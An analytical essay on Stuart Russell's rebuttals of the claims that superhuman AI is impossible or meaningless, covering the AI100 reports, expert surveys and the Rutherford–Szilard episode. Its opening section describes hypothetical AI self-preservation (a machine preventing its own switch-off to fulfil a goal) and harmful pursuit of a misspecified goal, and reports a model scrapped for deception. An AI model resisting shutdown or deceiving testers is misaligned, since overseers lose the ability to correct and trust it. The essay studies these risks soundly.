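# Stuart Russell's replies to the claims that superhuman AI is impossible or a meaningless idea

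## What Russell was answering and what his replies set out to show

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's bestselling textbook. In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, Russell (2019) argued that AI researchers had spent decades trying to match or exceed human intelligence while giving almost no thought to what happens if they succeed. Chapter 6 replies to people who see no problem. Two of the claims he answers there would end the discussion if they were true. One is that nobody can build superhuman AI, and the other is that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has so many dimensions.

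Russell's main worry is that people will give machines the wrong objectives. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify a goal and the machine works out which actions will achieve it. This works well enough while machines are weak, because people who get the goal wrong can switch the machine off, fix it and try again. Russell thinks they usually will get it wrong, since nobody can write down everything they care about. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His example is a very capable system told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It reads the whole biomedical literature in hours, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because testing millions of compounds on everybody at once is the quickest route to a cure. The off switch may not help either, because almost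 any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine a reason to stop people from using it. A machine told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is switched off.

The worry depends on both a badly specified goal and a superhuman ability to pursue it. Both denials concern only the ability. Russell thinks milder versions of the Midas problem already exist in social-media algorithms that maximise clicks by changing what users want. (Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, doubted that example and cited studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers.) But the catastrophe in the cancer story requires a machine that people cannot outwit. Without one, a badly specified goal is a serious but familiar sort of engineering problem.

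Russell still holds to this diagnosis. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in the interview reported in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, he now regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. People took it to mean machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unachievable.

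### Where the two denials stand in chapter 6

Russell sorts the responses he has met into three kinds: denial, deflection and instant solutions. Denial is the claim that the risk cannot be a real problem. Deflection means accepting that the problem is real but arguing for leaving it alone, on the grounds that nobody can control research, that AI also has benefits, or that talking about risks will frighten off the funders. Instant solutions include switching the machine off, sealing it in a box or merging with it.

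Russell has five headings under denial. In "It's complicated", he discusses the many dimensions of intelligence and criticizes a 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. In "It's impossible", he addresses the claim that nobody can build superhuman AI. His main example is a sentence from a 2016 report by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field. Two of the other headings cover the claims that it is too soon to worry and that the experts are not worried.

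The remaining heading is "Instantly regrettable remarks". Under it, Russell collects five arguments from well-known AI researchers, whom he doesn't name because, he says, they might like to take the arguments back. He refutes the arguments but calls his refutations "quite unnecessary". A typical argument is that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so nobody need worry about superhuman AI. Russell answers that intelligence is not the same as arithmetic, and that skill at arithmetic does not equip a calculator to take over anything.

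Russell's replies to the simpler remarks are short because each remark contains one obvious mistake. The calculator argument, for example, uses "superhuman" to mean "better than people at one task" in its premise and "better than people at whatever it takes to get one's way" in its conclusion. The claims that superhuman AI is impossible or meaningless are harder to answer. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the magazine version of the chapter, Russell introduces the point that intelligence has many dimensions as one of the "more sophisticated ideas". He accepts a good part of it, agreeing that it makes no sense to ask whether the Go program AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine. The claim of impossibility is also an old one. Alan Turing devoted much of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence to answering it, six years before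 AI had a name.

### Superhuman AI and AGI

A calculator outperforms humans only at arithmetic, so the definition of superhuman AI has to require breadth. The superhuman AI that worries Russell is a machine that outperforms humans across the abilities that matter for achieving goals in the world. This is a lower bar than the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, which would far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. A machine could write worse sonnets than a good poet and still be superhuman in Russell's sense.

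Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superhuman AI. It means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, describes it in *The Problem* (2024) as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do" and reports that the leading companies openly aim for it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell prefers the term "general-purpose AI", by which he means a system that could quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people, alone or in groups, perform well. He expects little or no gap between matching humans and exceeding them, because computers have such advantages in speed, memory and the rate at which they take in information that a system with full human generality would already be far ahead of people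 in many areas. If he is right, it is hard to accept AGI while ruling out superhuman AI.

### Four things "impossible" can mean

People who call superhuman AI impossible may have any of several claims in mind:

- It is logically impossible. The description contradicts itself, like a triangle with four sides.
- It is physically impossible. The description is consistent, but the laws of nature forbid the thing, as they seem to forbid signals faster than light.
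- It is practically impossible. Nature allows it, but people will never have the methods or the resources.
- It is impossible by some date. People may manage it one day, only not by 2040, or not in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

Each claim on the list implies those below it and none of those above. Any of the top three would remove the worry about superhuman AI if it were true and people had good reason to believe it. The claim about dates would only postpone the trouble. Russell compares the situation to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take. Forecasts also change. In 2019 Russell thought success "quite unlikely" in the next few years. In a text last revised in December 2025, MIRI would no longer rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

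Each claim would also need different evidence. Showing that superhuman AI is logically impossible would require a contradiction, and there is no obvious one in the idea of a machine that outperforms people at the things that matter. Showing that it is physically impossible would require a law of nature, and Russell asks what evidence there could even be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He adds, in answer to one of the regrettable remarks, that physics permits computers billions of times more powerful than a brain. This helps his case less than it appears to, since computing power alone is not ability, but it does mean that the obvious physical limit is a long way off. Practical impossibility is the hardest claim to pin down, because it is a prediction about everyone who will ever try, including people with much better machines to help them than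 anyone has now, and neither logic nor physics can settle it.

Some of the philosophical arguments that Russell cites in his notes do not fit on the list. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment describes a man who gives good answers in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if he is right, the man's answers are still good, and a machine that planned better than any human while understanding nothing would be just as hard to stop. The physicist Roger Penrose's doubts are more relevant, because he thinks that conscious brains exploit some physics that ordinary computation cannot reproduce, and that this limits what computers can do. But if brains are physical objects that exploit this physics, people might one day build a machine that does too.

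### What Russell has to show

In chapter 6, Russell argues that the claims that superhuman AI is impossible or meaningless give nobody grounds to relax. This does not require him to show that superhuman AI is coming, though he believes something close to that. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, retells his story of a World Economic Forum meeting at which he guessed, "strictly off the record", that superintelligent AI would arrive within his children's lifetime, and found the remark in the *Daily Telegraph* less than two hours later. In July 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that his research was about keeping power over "entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (CHAI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). His replies to the two claims would still hold if these forecasts turned out wrong. In the book he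 writes that he is not saying success will necessarily happen, only that it seems prudent to prepare.

Russell compares the situation to a bus driver with all of humanity on board who steers for a cliff as fast as the bus will go and tells the passengers not to worry, because the fuel will run out first. The passengers can reject this assurance without proving that the tank is full, because the driver hasn't looked at the gauge.

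The danger Russell describes depends on four conditions: people can build superhuman AI, they do build it, they give it a goal that differs from what they want, and they cannot correct it afterwards. The claims that superhuman AI is impossible or a meaningless idea deny the first condition. Such a denial is enough to dismiss the danger only if it is close to certain. If it has, say, a nine-in-ten chance of being right, a one-in-ten chance remains that superhuman AI is possible, and with everyone's life at stake, that is reason enough to examine the other conditions. If both claims fail, the first condition may hold, but Russell still has to argue for the other three, which he does mostly outside chapter 6.

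At the end of the chapter, Russell charges the sceptics with not having "even tried to explain why superintelligent AI systems will never be developed". A fair objection to this burden of proof is that hardly anyone can prove that something will never happen, and if every catastrophe that nobody can rule out deserved attention, there would be no end to them. Russell answers this elsewhere, among the regrettable remarks. One of the unnamed researchers had argued that people don't lose sleep over black holes appearing near the Earth, so they shouldn't lose sleep over superintelligence. Russell replies that if most of the world's physicists were working to make such black holes, people would surely ask them whether it was safe. The burden of proof shifts because people are deliberately trying to build the thing in question, which is not in dispute for AI.

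A reader might say that this seems right only up to a point, because asking whether something is safe takes little effort and attention is scarce.

Dihal objects along these lines. She thinks too many people already write about superintelligence while existing AI does harm through unjust algorithms and data centres that consume a lot of resources, and that if "a few" brilliant people are to work on the problem, it should be only a few. Her objection is about priorities and does not depend on superhuman AI being impossible or meaningless. Slate Star Codex, by contrast, thinks Russell is asking for little. On its reading, he assumes no sudden takeoff or swarms of nanobots, only that if technology keeps advancing, AI will at some point become smarter than humans and "maybe we should worry about this". Russell's replies require slightly less than that, since they would still hold if AI only might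 become smarter than humans.

### The limit Russell concedes

Russell does grant the other side one thing, and he grants it in chapter 5, before the debate proper begins. He is discussing Good's "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that designs machines better than people do designs a better one still, which does the same again. Russell points out that the returns might diminish. Suppose, he says in a note, that a 16 percent improvement in intelligence lets a machine make a further 8 percent improvement, which leads to one of 4 percent, and so on by halves. The total is then

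1.16 × 1.08 × 1.04 × 1.02 × … ≈ 1.36

and the process stalls about 36 percent above where it started. In such a world, Russell reasons, people would run out of steam even sooner than the machines, and so would not create superintelligence either. This is a bit quick. If the starting point was already at human level, a machine 36 percent above it is superhuman, and Russell worries about slightly superhuman machines too. Diminishing returns of this kind would rule out the runaway explosion and leave the more modest machine standing.

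Russell has never heard a serious argument that any given level of machine intelligence lies beyond human ingenuity, but he supposes "one must concede it's logically possible". In terms of the list above, he grants that practical impossibility is a coherent hypothesis. This is a small concession, since it is also logically possible that nobody will ever cure the common cold. He puts no probability on the hypothesis and refuses to "bet the future of the human race on it".

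Russell has two separate reasons for refusing to bet that AI will hit a limit. The first is that the stake is so large that the bet would be a bad one even if a limit were fairly likely. The second is that betting against human ingenuity "seems like a losing strategy", which is a claim about the odds and needs a track record to support it. His evidence is mainly one episode from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine.

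### The denials against each other

Someone seeking reassurance about superhuman AI cannot consistently claim both that it is impossible and that the idea is meaningless. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless, so is the claim that nobody can build a machine smarter than humans. Russell answers the two claims separately and does not press this point, perhaps because different people hold them.

A careful sceptic could make the two claims consistent by arguing that "superhuman AI" has no meaning as it stands, and that on any meaning someone gives it, the machine is either impossible or harmless. This position takes far more work to defend than either claim alone, because the sceptic has to go through the possible meanings one by one, including "better than people at getting its way when goals conflict".

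If the idea of superhuman AI is meaningless, so is any warning that depends on it, including Russell's. He admits in chapter 5 that he doubts machine intelligence will ever fit strictly on a linear scale. But he can state his worry without ranking anyone's intelligence. When a person and a superintelligent machine have conflicting goals, he writes, "the machine gets what it wants and you don't". Someone can understand that sentence, and fear that it might come true, without any view on how to combine the dimensions of intelligence into a single measure, although Russell would still need to explain which abilities decide who wins.

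## The 2016 AI100 report: is superhuman AI probably impossible?

Russell's main example of the claim that nobody can build superhuman AI is half a sentence from *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). This was the first report of AI100, a study meant to run for at least a century, with a new panel of experts roughly every five years. The panel opens its overview by dismissing the frightening AI of films and novels as fiction. It then says that AI is already changing daily life, almost entirely for the better, and that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The next sentence is about safer driving and helping children learn.

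The committee that oversees AI100 asked the panel only how AI was likely to affect a typical North American city by 2030, and the panel chose eight areas of city life, such as transport, healthcare and policing. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the seventeen-member panel, which included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Russell also argues with Brooks and Etzioni individually. Etzioni had compared warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into the looms. Russell replies that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that a fission reaction needs controlling. Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would have to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell thinks the program might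 understand this but have no reason to stop, because the problems concern things that people left out of the goal.

Neither dispute is about whether anyone can build superhuman AI. Brooks even supposes, for the sake of argument, that such a program exists. So the claim of impossibility appears only in the half-sentence in the overview.

### What Russell says against it

Russell complains that the panel offers "no arguments or evidence whatever", which is very nearly right. The closest it comes to an argument is observing that each AI system at the time did one job and had taken years of focused research. Grosz and Stone (2018) later expanded on this in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. (Barbara Grosz chaired the overseeing committee.) They pointed out that driving a car and folding laundry make very different demands on reasoning and need different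 algorithms, so people are wrong to assume that a machine that can do one could soon do the other. That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it doesn't show that nobody could build AI differently, and the panel doesn't try to show this.

Russell asks rhetorically what could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms a brain. This goes a little too far, because people have excellent evidence for some sweeping claims of this kind. They know that no arrangement of atoms will outrun light, without testing them all, because a well-confirmed theory rules it out. Someone might in principle discover a theory of intelligence that sets an upper limit and shows that brains have reached it. The stronger version of Russell's point is that nobody has such a theory, and the panel didn't claim to have one.

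He also compares the panel to a group of leading cancer biologists who announce that they have been fooling everyone and have always known there will never be a cure. He is shocked that AI researchers would say this of their own field's long-term goal when "barrier after barrier is being breached". The comparison doesn't fit everyone on the panel. Many AI researchers have spent their careers on narrow systems without promising a general one, much as an oncologist can work on better treatments without expecting a cure for all cancers. Still, the comparison makes it hard to see why the remark should reassure anyone, since people would want to know how the cancer biologists had found out.

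### From brains to something better than brains

The question about atoms contains a positive argument. A human brain is an arrangement of atoms and produces human-level intelligence, so the laws of nature allow human-level intelligence. Anyone who rejects this argument has to deny either that brains are physical or that their physical workings account for what people can do.

Getting from there to superhuman intelligence takes one more premise, that physics allows something more intelligent than the human brain, and this premise looks safe. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts. Its signals travel at around a hundred metres per second at best, while signals in electronics travel at a good fraction of the speed of light. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, so it would not be expected to keep increasing intelligence once the drawbacks outweighed the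 benefits. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this process had stopped exactly at a ceiling set by physics. Even if it had, a machine that thought no better than a clever person, but a hundred times as fast, or in ten thousand copies that shared what they learned, would still beat people at most things where time and effort count.

The argument can't show that people will manage to build superhuman AI. Stars prove that fusion is physically possible, but physicists have spent about seventy years trying to build a practical fusion power station. If the panel meant that superhuman robots are probably beyond human engineering, it could accept everything in the last two paragraphs and still stand by its statement. Russell's case against that claim depends on the precedent of Rutherford and Szilard.

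### Is Russell fair to the panel?

Russell restates the report's sentence about film robots as the view that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible". He drops the sentence's "probably" and adds "human-level", and a member of the panel could reasonably object to both changes. A race of robots would also need bodies, and the panel had separate reasons to doubt that those would come soon. It expected technical constraints and the cost of reliable mechanical devices to limit commercial robots to narrow uses for the foreseeable future.

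This narrow reading makes the sentence easier to defend, but Russell's worry doesn't depend on machines having bodies. If the panel was ruling out only a race of androids, it gave readers no reason to worry less about a very capable system in a data centre with a badly specified goal. If it was ruling out superhuman AI in general, the sentence is relevant but unsupported. Russell should have kept the word "probably", but his argument needs only a modest chance that the panel is wrong.

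To be fair to the panel, I also need to consider what its leaders wrote beyond that one sentence.

The executive summary makes a much more careful claim, that the panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This covers only the near future, and it was easy to defend in 2016. Two years later Grosz and Stone described generalized intelligence as "much further from realization" than specialized systems, and wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". These descriptions make it sound distant, but not necessarily impossible. Russell relied heavily on the half-sentence in the overview, which was probably worded more loosely than the panel's considered opinion.

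He suspects that the main reason for it was tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against what look like attacks on AI. Grosz and Stone's account gives this some support. They recall that one of the messages the panel chose to highlight was that misunderstandings about AI could "fuel opposition to technologies with the potential to benefit everyone", so the panel was open about wanting to protect the field. But the panel may also have included a flourish that nobody thought hard about. It drafted its sections in a single day-long session at a conference before revising them, and in its acknowledgments it thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees".

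In any case, whether the panel was being defensive has no bearing on whether its sentence is true. Russell had objected to ad hominem argument in a 2016 exchange with Etzioni, and his suspicion about the panel comes close to the same thing. It is acceptable because he speculates about motive only after looking for the panel's argument and finding none.

### Had AI researchers said this before?

To his knowledge, Russell writes, no serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible before the AI100 panel did. Etzioni had collected some relevant evidence that same year. He put one question to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest major scientific society. When, he asked, would people achieve superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human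 brains in practically every field? Of 193 fellows, 80 answered:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

So twenty eminent researchers thought it would never happen. This doesn't quite refute Russell, because he was talking about public statements and they answered anonymously. "Never" is also a weaker claim than "impossible", since someone might expect people to decide against building it. But their answers do make "volte-face", his word for the panel's remark, look wrong, because a sizeable minority of the field seems to have believed something like this already. An older, public exception is Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the most admired AI programs of the early 1970s. He and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) that nobody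 can program a computer to be intelligent.

Etzioni, however, counted everything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and published his results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about this in a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni counted him among the unworried.

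Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, since expecting something is not the same as thinking it inevitable. Etzioni replied that they all agreed the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom, and left their remaining differences for time to settle.

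### Two arguments the panel might have used

Others have since tried to supply what the panel left out. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue roughly as follows. Human intelligence is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system. The parts of such a system keep changing how they interact, it has no fixed boundary with its surroundings, and its past behaviour is not a reliable sample of its future behaviour. Mathematics can't model such systems well enough to reproduce what they do, and computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer will ever have human-level general intelligence, let alone superhuman intelligence. One of their main examples is conversation, in which each remark changes the context for the next, so a machine has no stable pattern to learn from.

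In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replied to arguments that it is. He thinks these arguments show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics, and that they haven't ruled out new kinds of theory. He also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model, which seems to me the decisive reply.

A machine has to get good results to outperform a person at planning or chemistry, but it doesn't have to copy the nervous system to get them, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. The example of conversation is also much less convincing now that so many people talk to chatbots every day.

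The second argument comes from the theory of computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in various situations and can use any learning method. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and it only has to do so noticeably more often than chance. They prove that this task is intractable, meaning that as the situations get more complex, the time any method needs grows so quickly that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. The proof assumes, as nearly all experts do, that a large family of hard puzzles has no fast general solution. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that human-like AI may be possible in principle, but claim that nobody will get it in practice by learning from data.

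Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. A theorem of this kind covers every pattern of behaviour that the data could contain, including very difficult ones that no human would produce. Real human behaviour comes from brains and is highly structured, so a learning method suited to that structure may do well even if no practical method works for every possible pattern. Similarly, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training a network of just three artificial neurons is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now train networks with millions of them. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the actual data are hard to learn from with the methods people use. Even then,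 the theorem would cover only the imitation of people, whereas AlphaGo's successors learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games.

Neither argument succeeds, but both are the right kind of answer to Russell's question about what evidence there could be, because each offers a general reason why a whole class of machines must fail.

### AI100 in 2021 and 2026

The second AI100 panel's report, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2022), first appeared in September 2021 and has a chapter on general intelligence, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* The panel describes real progress towards systems that learn without human labels and carry skills from one task to another, and it considers the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, a promising tool. But it judges AI "very far from human abilities"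 in common sense, in grasping causes and in drawing analogies. It adds that machines may never gain general intelligence "without being more tightly coupled to the physical world". This is a much weaker claim than the one from 2016, because it names a condition that engineers could try to meet by giving the machine sensors and a body.

The third panel, which reported in November 2026, took a very different tone. In *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) quotes its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, as saying that powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". Eight years earlier, the first panel's chair had called general-purpose AI science fiction. Smith (2026) lists the third panel's twelve main findings in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One is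 that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The third panel has not formally withdrawn the first panel's sentence, since none of these findings is about whether superhuman AI is possible, but it has abandoned the contrast between sober science and the movies that the sentence relied on.

According to Smith's summary, mathematics is among the fields that people had believed to be beyond AI's reach and that AI is now transforming. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. This bears directly on the question about atoms, because an arrangement of atoms that is not a brain has now outperformed the best human brains at one of the hardest things they do. Finding a proof takes new ideas, unlike a calculator's arithmetic, so these results also refute any general argument that machines can only recombine what people already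 know. They don't establish superhuman AI in the broad sense, since mathematics is unusual in letting a machine check its own answers, and a system can be very good at proofs but poor at things people find easy. A sceptic can still hold that some necessary ability will stay out of reach, but now has to say which one and why the reason didn't apply to mathematics.

Sceptics sometimes cite a survey by AAAI, the society whose fellows Etzioni had polled. A panel convened by AAAI (2025), which included Russell, Stone and Wooldridge, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and about three-quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered only current approaches, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect some other design to succeed. The 2026 AI100 panel seems to share this view. It found that scaling was running short of good data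 and affordable computing power, and, as Constantin reports, it expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for machines to reason.

Experts' doubts about methods have a mixed record. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge gave a talk on the new report in which he discussed why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The error has persisted since 2021. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that forecasters with the best records on geopolitics had done even worse. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

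## Rutherford and Szilard in 1933: what the precedent shows

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was the most eminent nuclear physicist alive. On 11 September he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that anyone who sought a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany that spring, was in London. As Russell tells it, Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* at breakfast the next day, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy had gone "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours".

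Russell had already used the story in 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where it is his entire answer to people who think superintelligent AI will never happen. That version leaves out the breakfast and the walk. It has one sentence for 11 September and one for 12 September, and Rutherford speaks "with utter confidence". In 2016 Rutherford dismisses power from "these atoms", and in the book from "the atoms". The difference is small, but it matters which atoms he had in mind and which ways of transforming them.

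### What Rutherford ruled out

The report in *The Times*, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes at length, shows that Rutherford was discussing a particular method. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine in his Cambridge laboratory that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If every proton carries one million electron volts, the protons carry in total about six million times as much energy as the splits release. Rutherford called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" in the first half of a sentence, and Russell quotes only the second half, the remark about moonshine.

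Badash and colleagues give another version of the remark, in which Rutherford says that people who think they can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" are talking moonshine. That version was true, and Szilard's idea did not refute it, because nobody could have built a reactor with the means and knowledge of 1933.

Other versions are more sweeping. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a one-sentence cable printed in Rutherford's native New Zealand, reported him as saying that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic power to be moonshine. A cable that short would lose any qualifications he made. But a 1939 biography also quotes him as telling the meeting that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. He probably said both that the known methods were hopeless and that he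 doubted anyone would find better ones. This is weaker than "completely impossible", Russell's summary elsewhere in the book, and closer to the AI100 panel's "probably".

Rutherford may not even have meant his remark. In an article summarised by Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. There is some support for this in what Rutherford said at other times. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would succeed in releasing this energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he quietly told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country. However, in a public lecture in 1936 he said the discovery of slow neutrons "opens up new possibilities" for getting energy out of atoms, which would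 be odd if he were trying to hide those possibilities. A simpler explanation for the remark seems to be that excited newspaper stories irritated him.

Physicists were divided over atomic energy, although Russell makes Rutherford the spokesman for a "physics establishment" that thought it impossible. When the Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's speech, three agreed with him, but Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, said releasing atomic energy was "purely a matter of marksmanship". In Russia in 1934, Lev Landau remarked that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons set off and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". This was essentially the idea Szilard was keeping secret. So anyone who had surveyed the experts in 1933 or 1934, instead of listening only to the most famous one, would have had good reason to keep an open mind.

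### From the idea to a reactor

Cockcroft and Walton's machine wasted energy because the experimenter had to accelerate every proton, and nearly all of them missed. In a chain reaction, the reaction supplies its own projectiles. Neutrons suit this well because they have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. Suppose that a nucleus of some element splits when a neutron hits it, and gives off two neutrons as it does so. If both of these hit other nuclei, one split leads to two, those two lead to four, and after *n* steps there are 2ⁿ. After eighty steps the splits add up to

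1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁸⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴

which is roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter has had to supply one neutron.

Some neutrons escape or are absorbed without splitting a nucleus, so whether the reaction grows depends on how many neutrons from each split, on average, cause another. If the average is 0.9, a thousand splits dwindle to about five after fifty steps. If it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor, and if it stays well above 1, the result is a bomb. Europhysics News (2011) can therefore call Rutherford's remark true of a single reaction and still say that a chain reaction transforms the situation.

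The date of 12 September is less certain than Russell makes it sound. Szilard recalled only that the idea came to him as he crossed a London street in the autumn of 1933, brooding on Rutherford's remark. On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein mentions disputes about the exact timing. Badash and colleagues give an order of events that would hardly fit into a day. In their account, Szilard first went to Cambridge and proposed a different chain reaction to Rutherford, one that used protons and helium nuclei. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything and was so annoyed that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. Szilard turned to neutrons only after this meeting.

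A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect Russell's argument, but "essentially solved" is a more serious exaggeration. Szilard had worked out what would happen if an element absorbed one neutron and released two, but he didn't know of any such element. The patent he applied for in 1934 is, in Wellerstein's words, "kind of a confused mess". Much of it describes carbon and beryllium passing neutrons back and forth, so that each reaction causes only one more, and it relies on bound clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Szilard did include a beryllium reaction that doubles the number of neutrons, but it uses up energy instead of releasing it. A wrong published value for the mass of helium had misled him by making beryllium appear to have energy to release.

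Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements one by one, but he couldn't raise the £2,000 he thought it would cost. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable at the time to regard him as something of a crank.

The element Szilard needed was uranium. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already firing neutrons at it and splitting its nuclei, but mistook the products for new elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin identified one of the products as barium, which is a little over half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two. At the end of December Szilard, who had given up on another candidate, indium, wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Within weeks he cabled London to ignore the letter and wrote to the financier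 Lewis Strauss about a "very sensational" development, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission* records.

Physicists in Paris and New York soon found that each split releases more than two neutrons on average. Szilard carried out one of these experiments with Walter Zinn. Russell writes that Szilard had "demonstrated a nuclear chain reaction in his laboratory" before the war, but he had only detected the neutrons that would make one possible. The first sustained chain reaction came in Chicago on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after Rutherford's speech. Before that, Fermi's team had built dozens of experimental piles and obtained graphite and uranium purer than any produced before.

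### What one precedent can support

The episode shows that an eminent expert's confidence that something cannot be done is weak evidence when no law of nature forbids it. The expert may be judging only by known methods, and can't know what somebody will think of next. Experts' predictions were no better even as the discovery of fission approached. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed. Shortly before the discovery, an official at the US National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically".

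One story can't establish how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, especially a story that people remember because the expert turned out to be wrong. Yet Slate Star Codex opens its review of Russell's book, only half in jest, with Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". If eminent scientists had made a hundred such denials and ninety-five had held up, people would still tell the stories of the five that failed and not the others. To find out how often experts are wrong about this, someone would have to collect their denials without regard to how they turned out, and Russell cites no such study.

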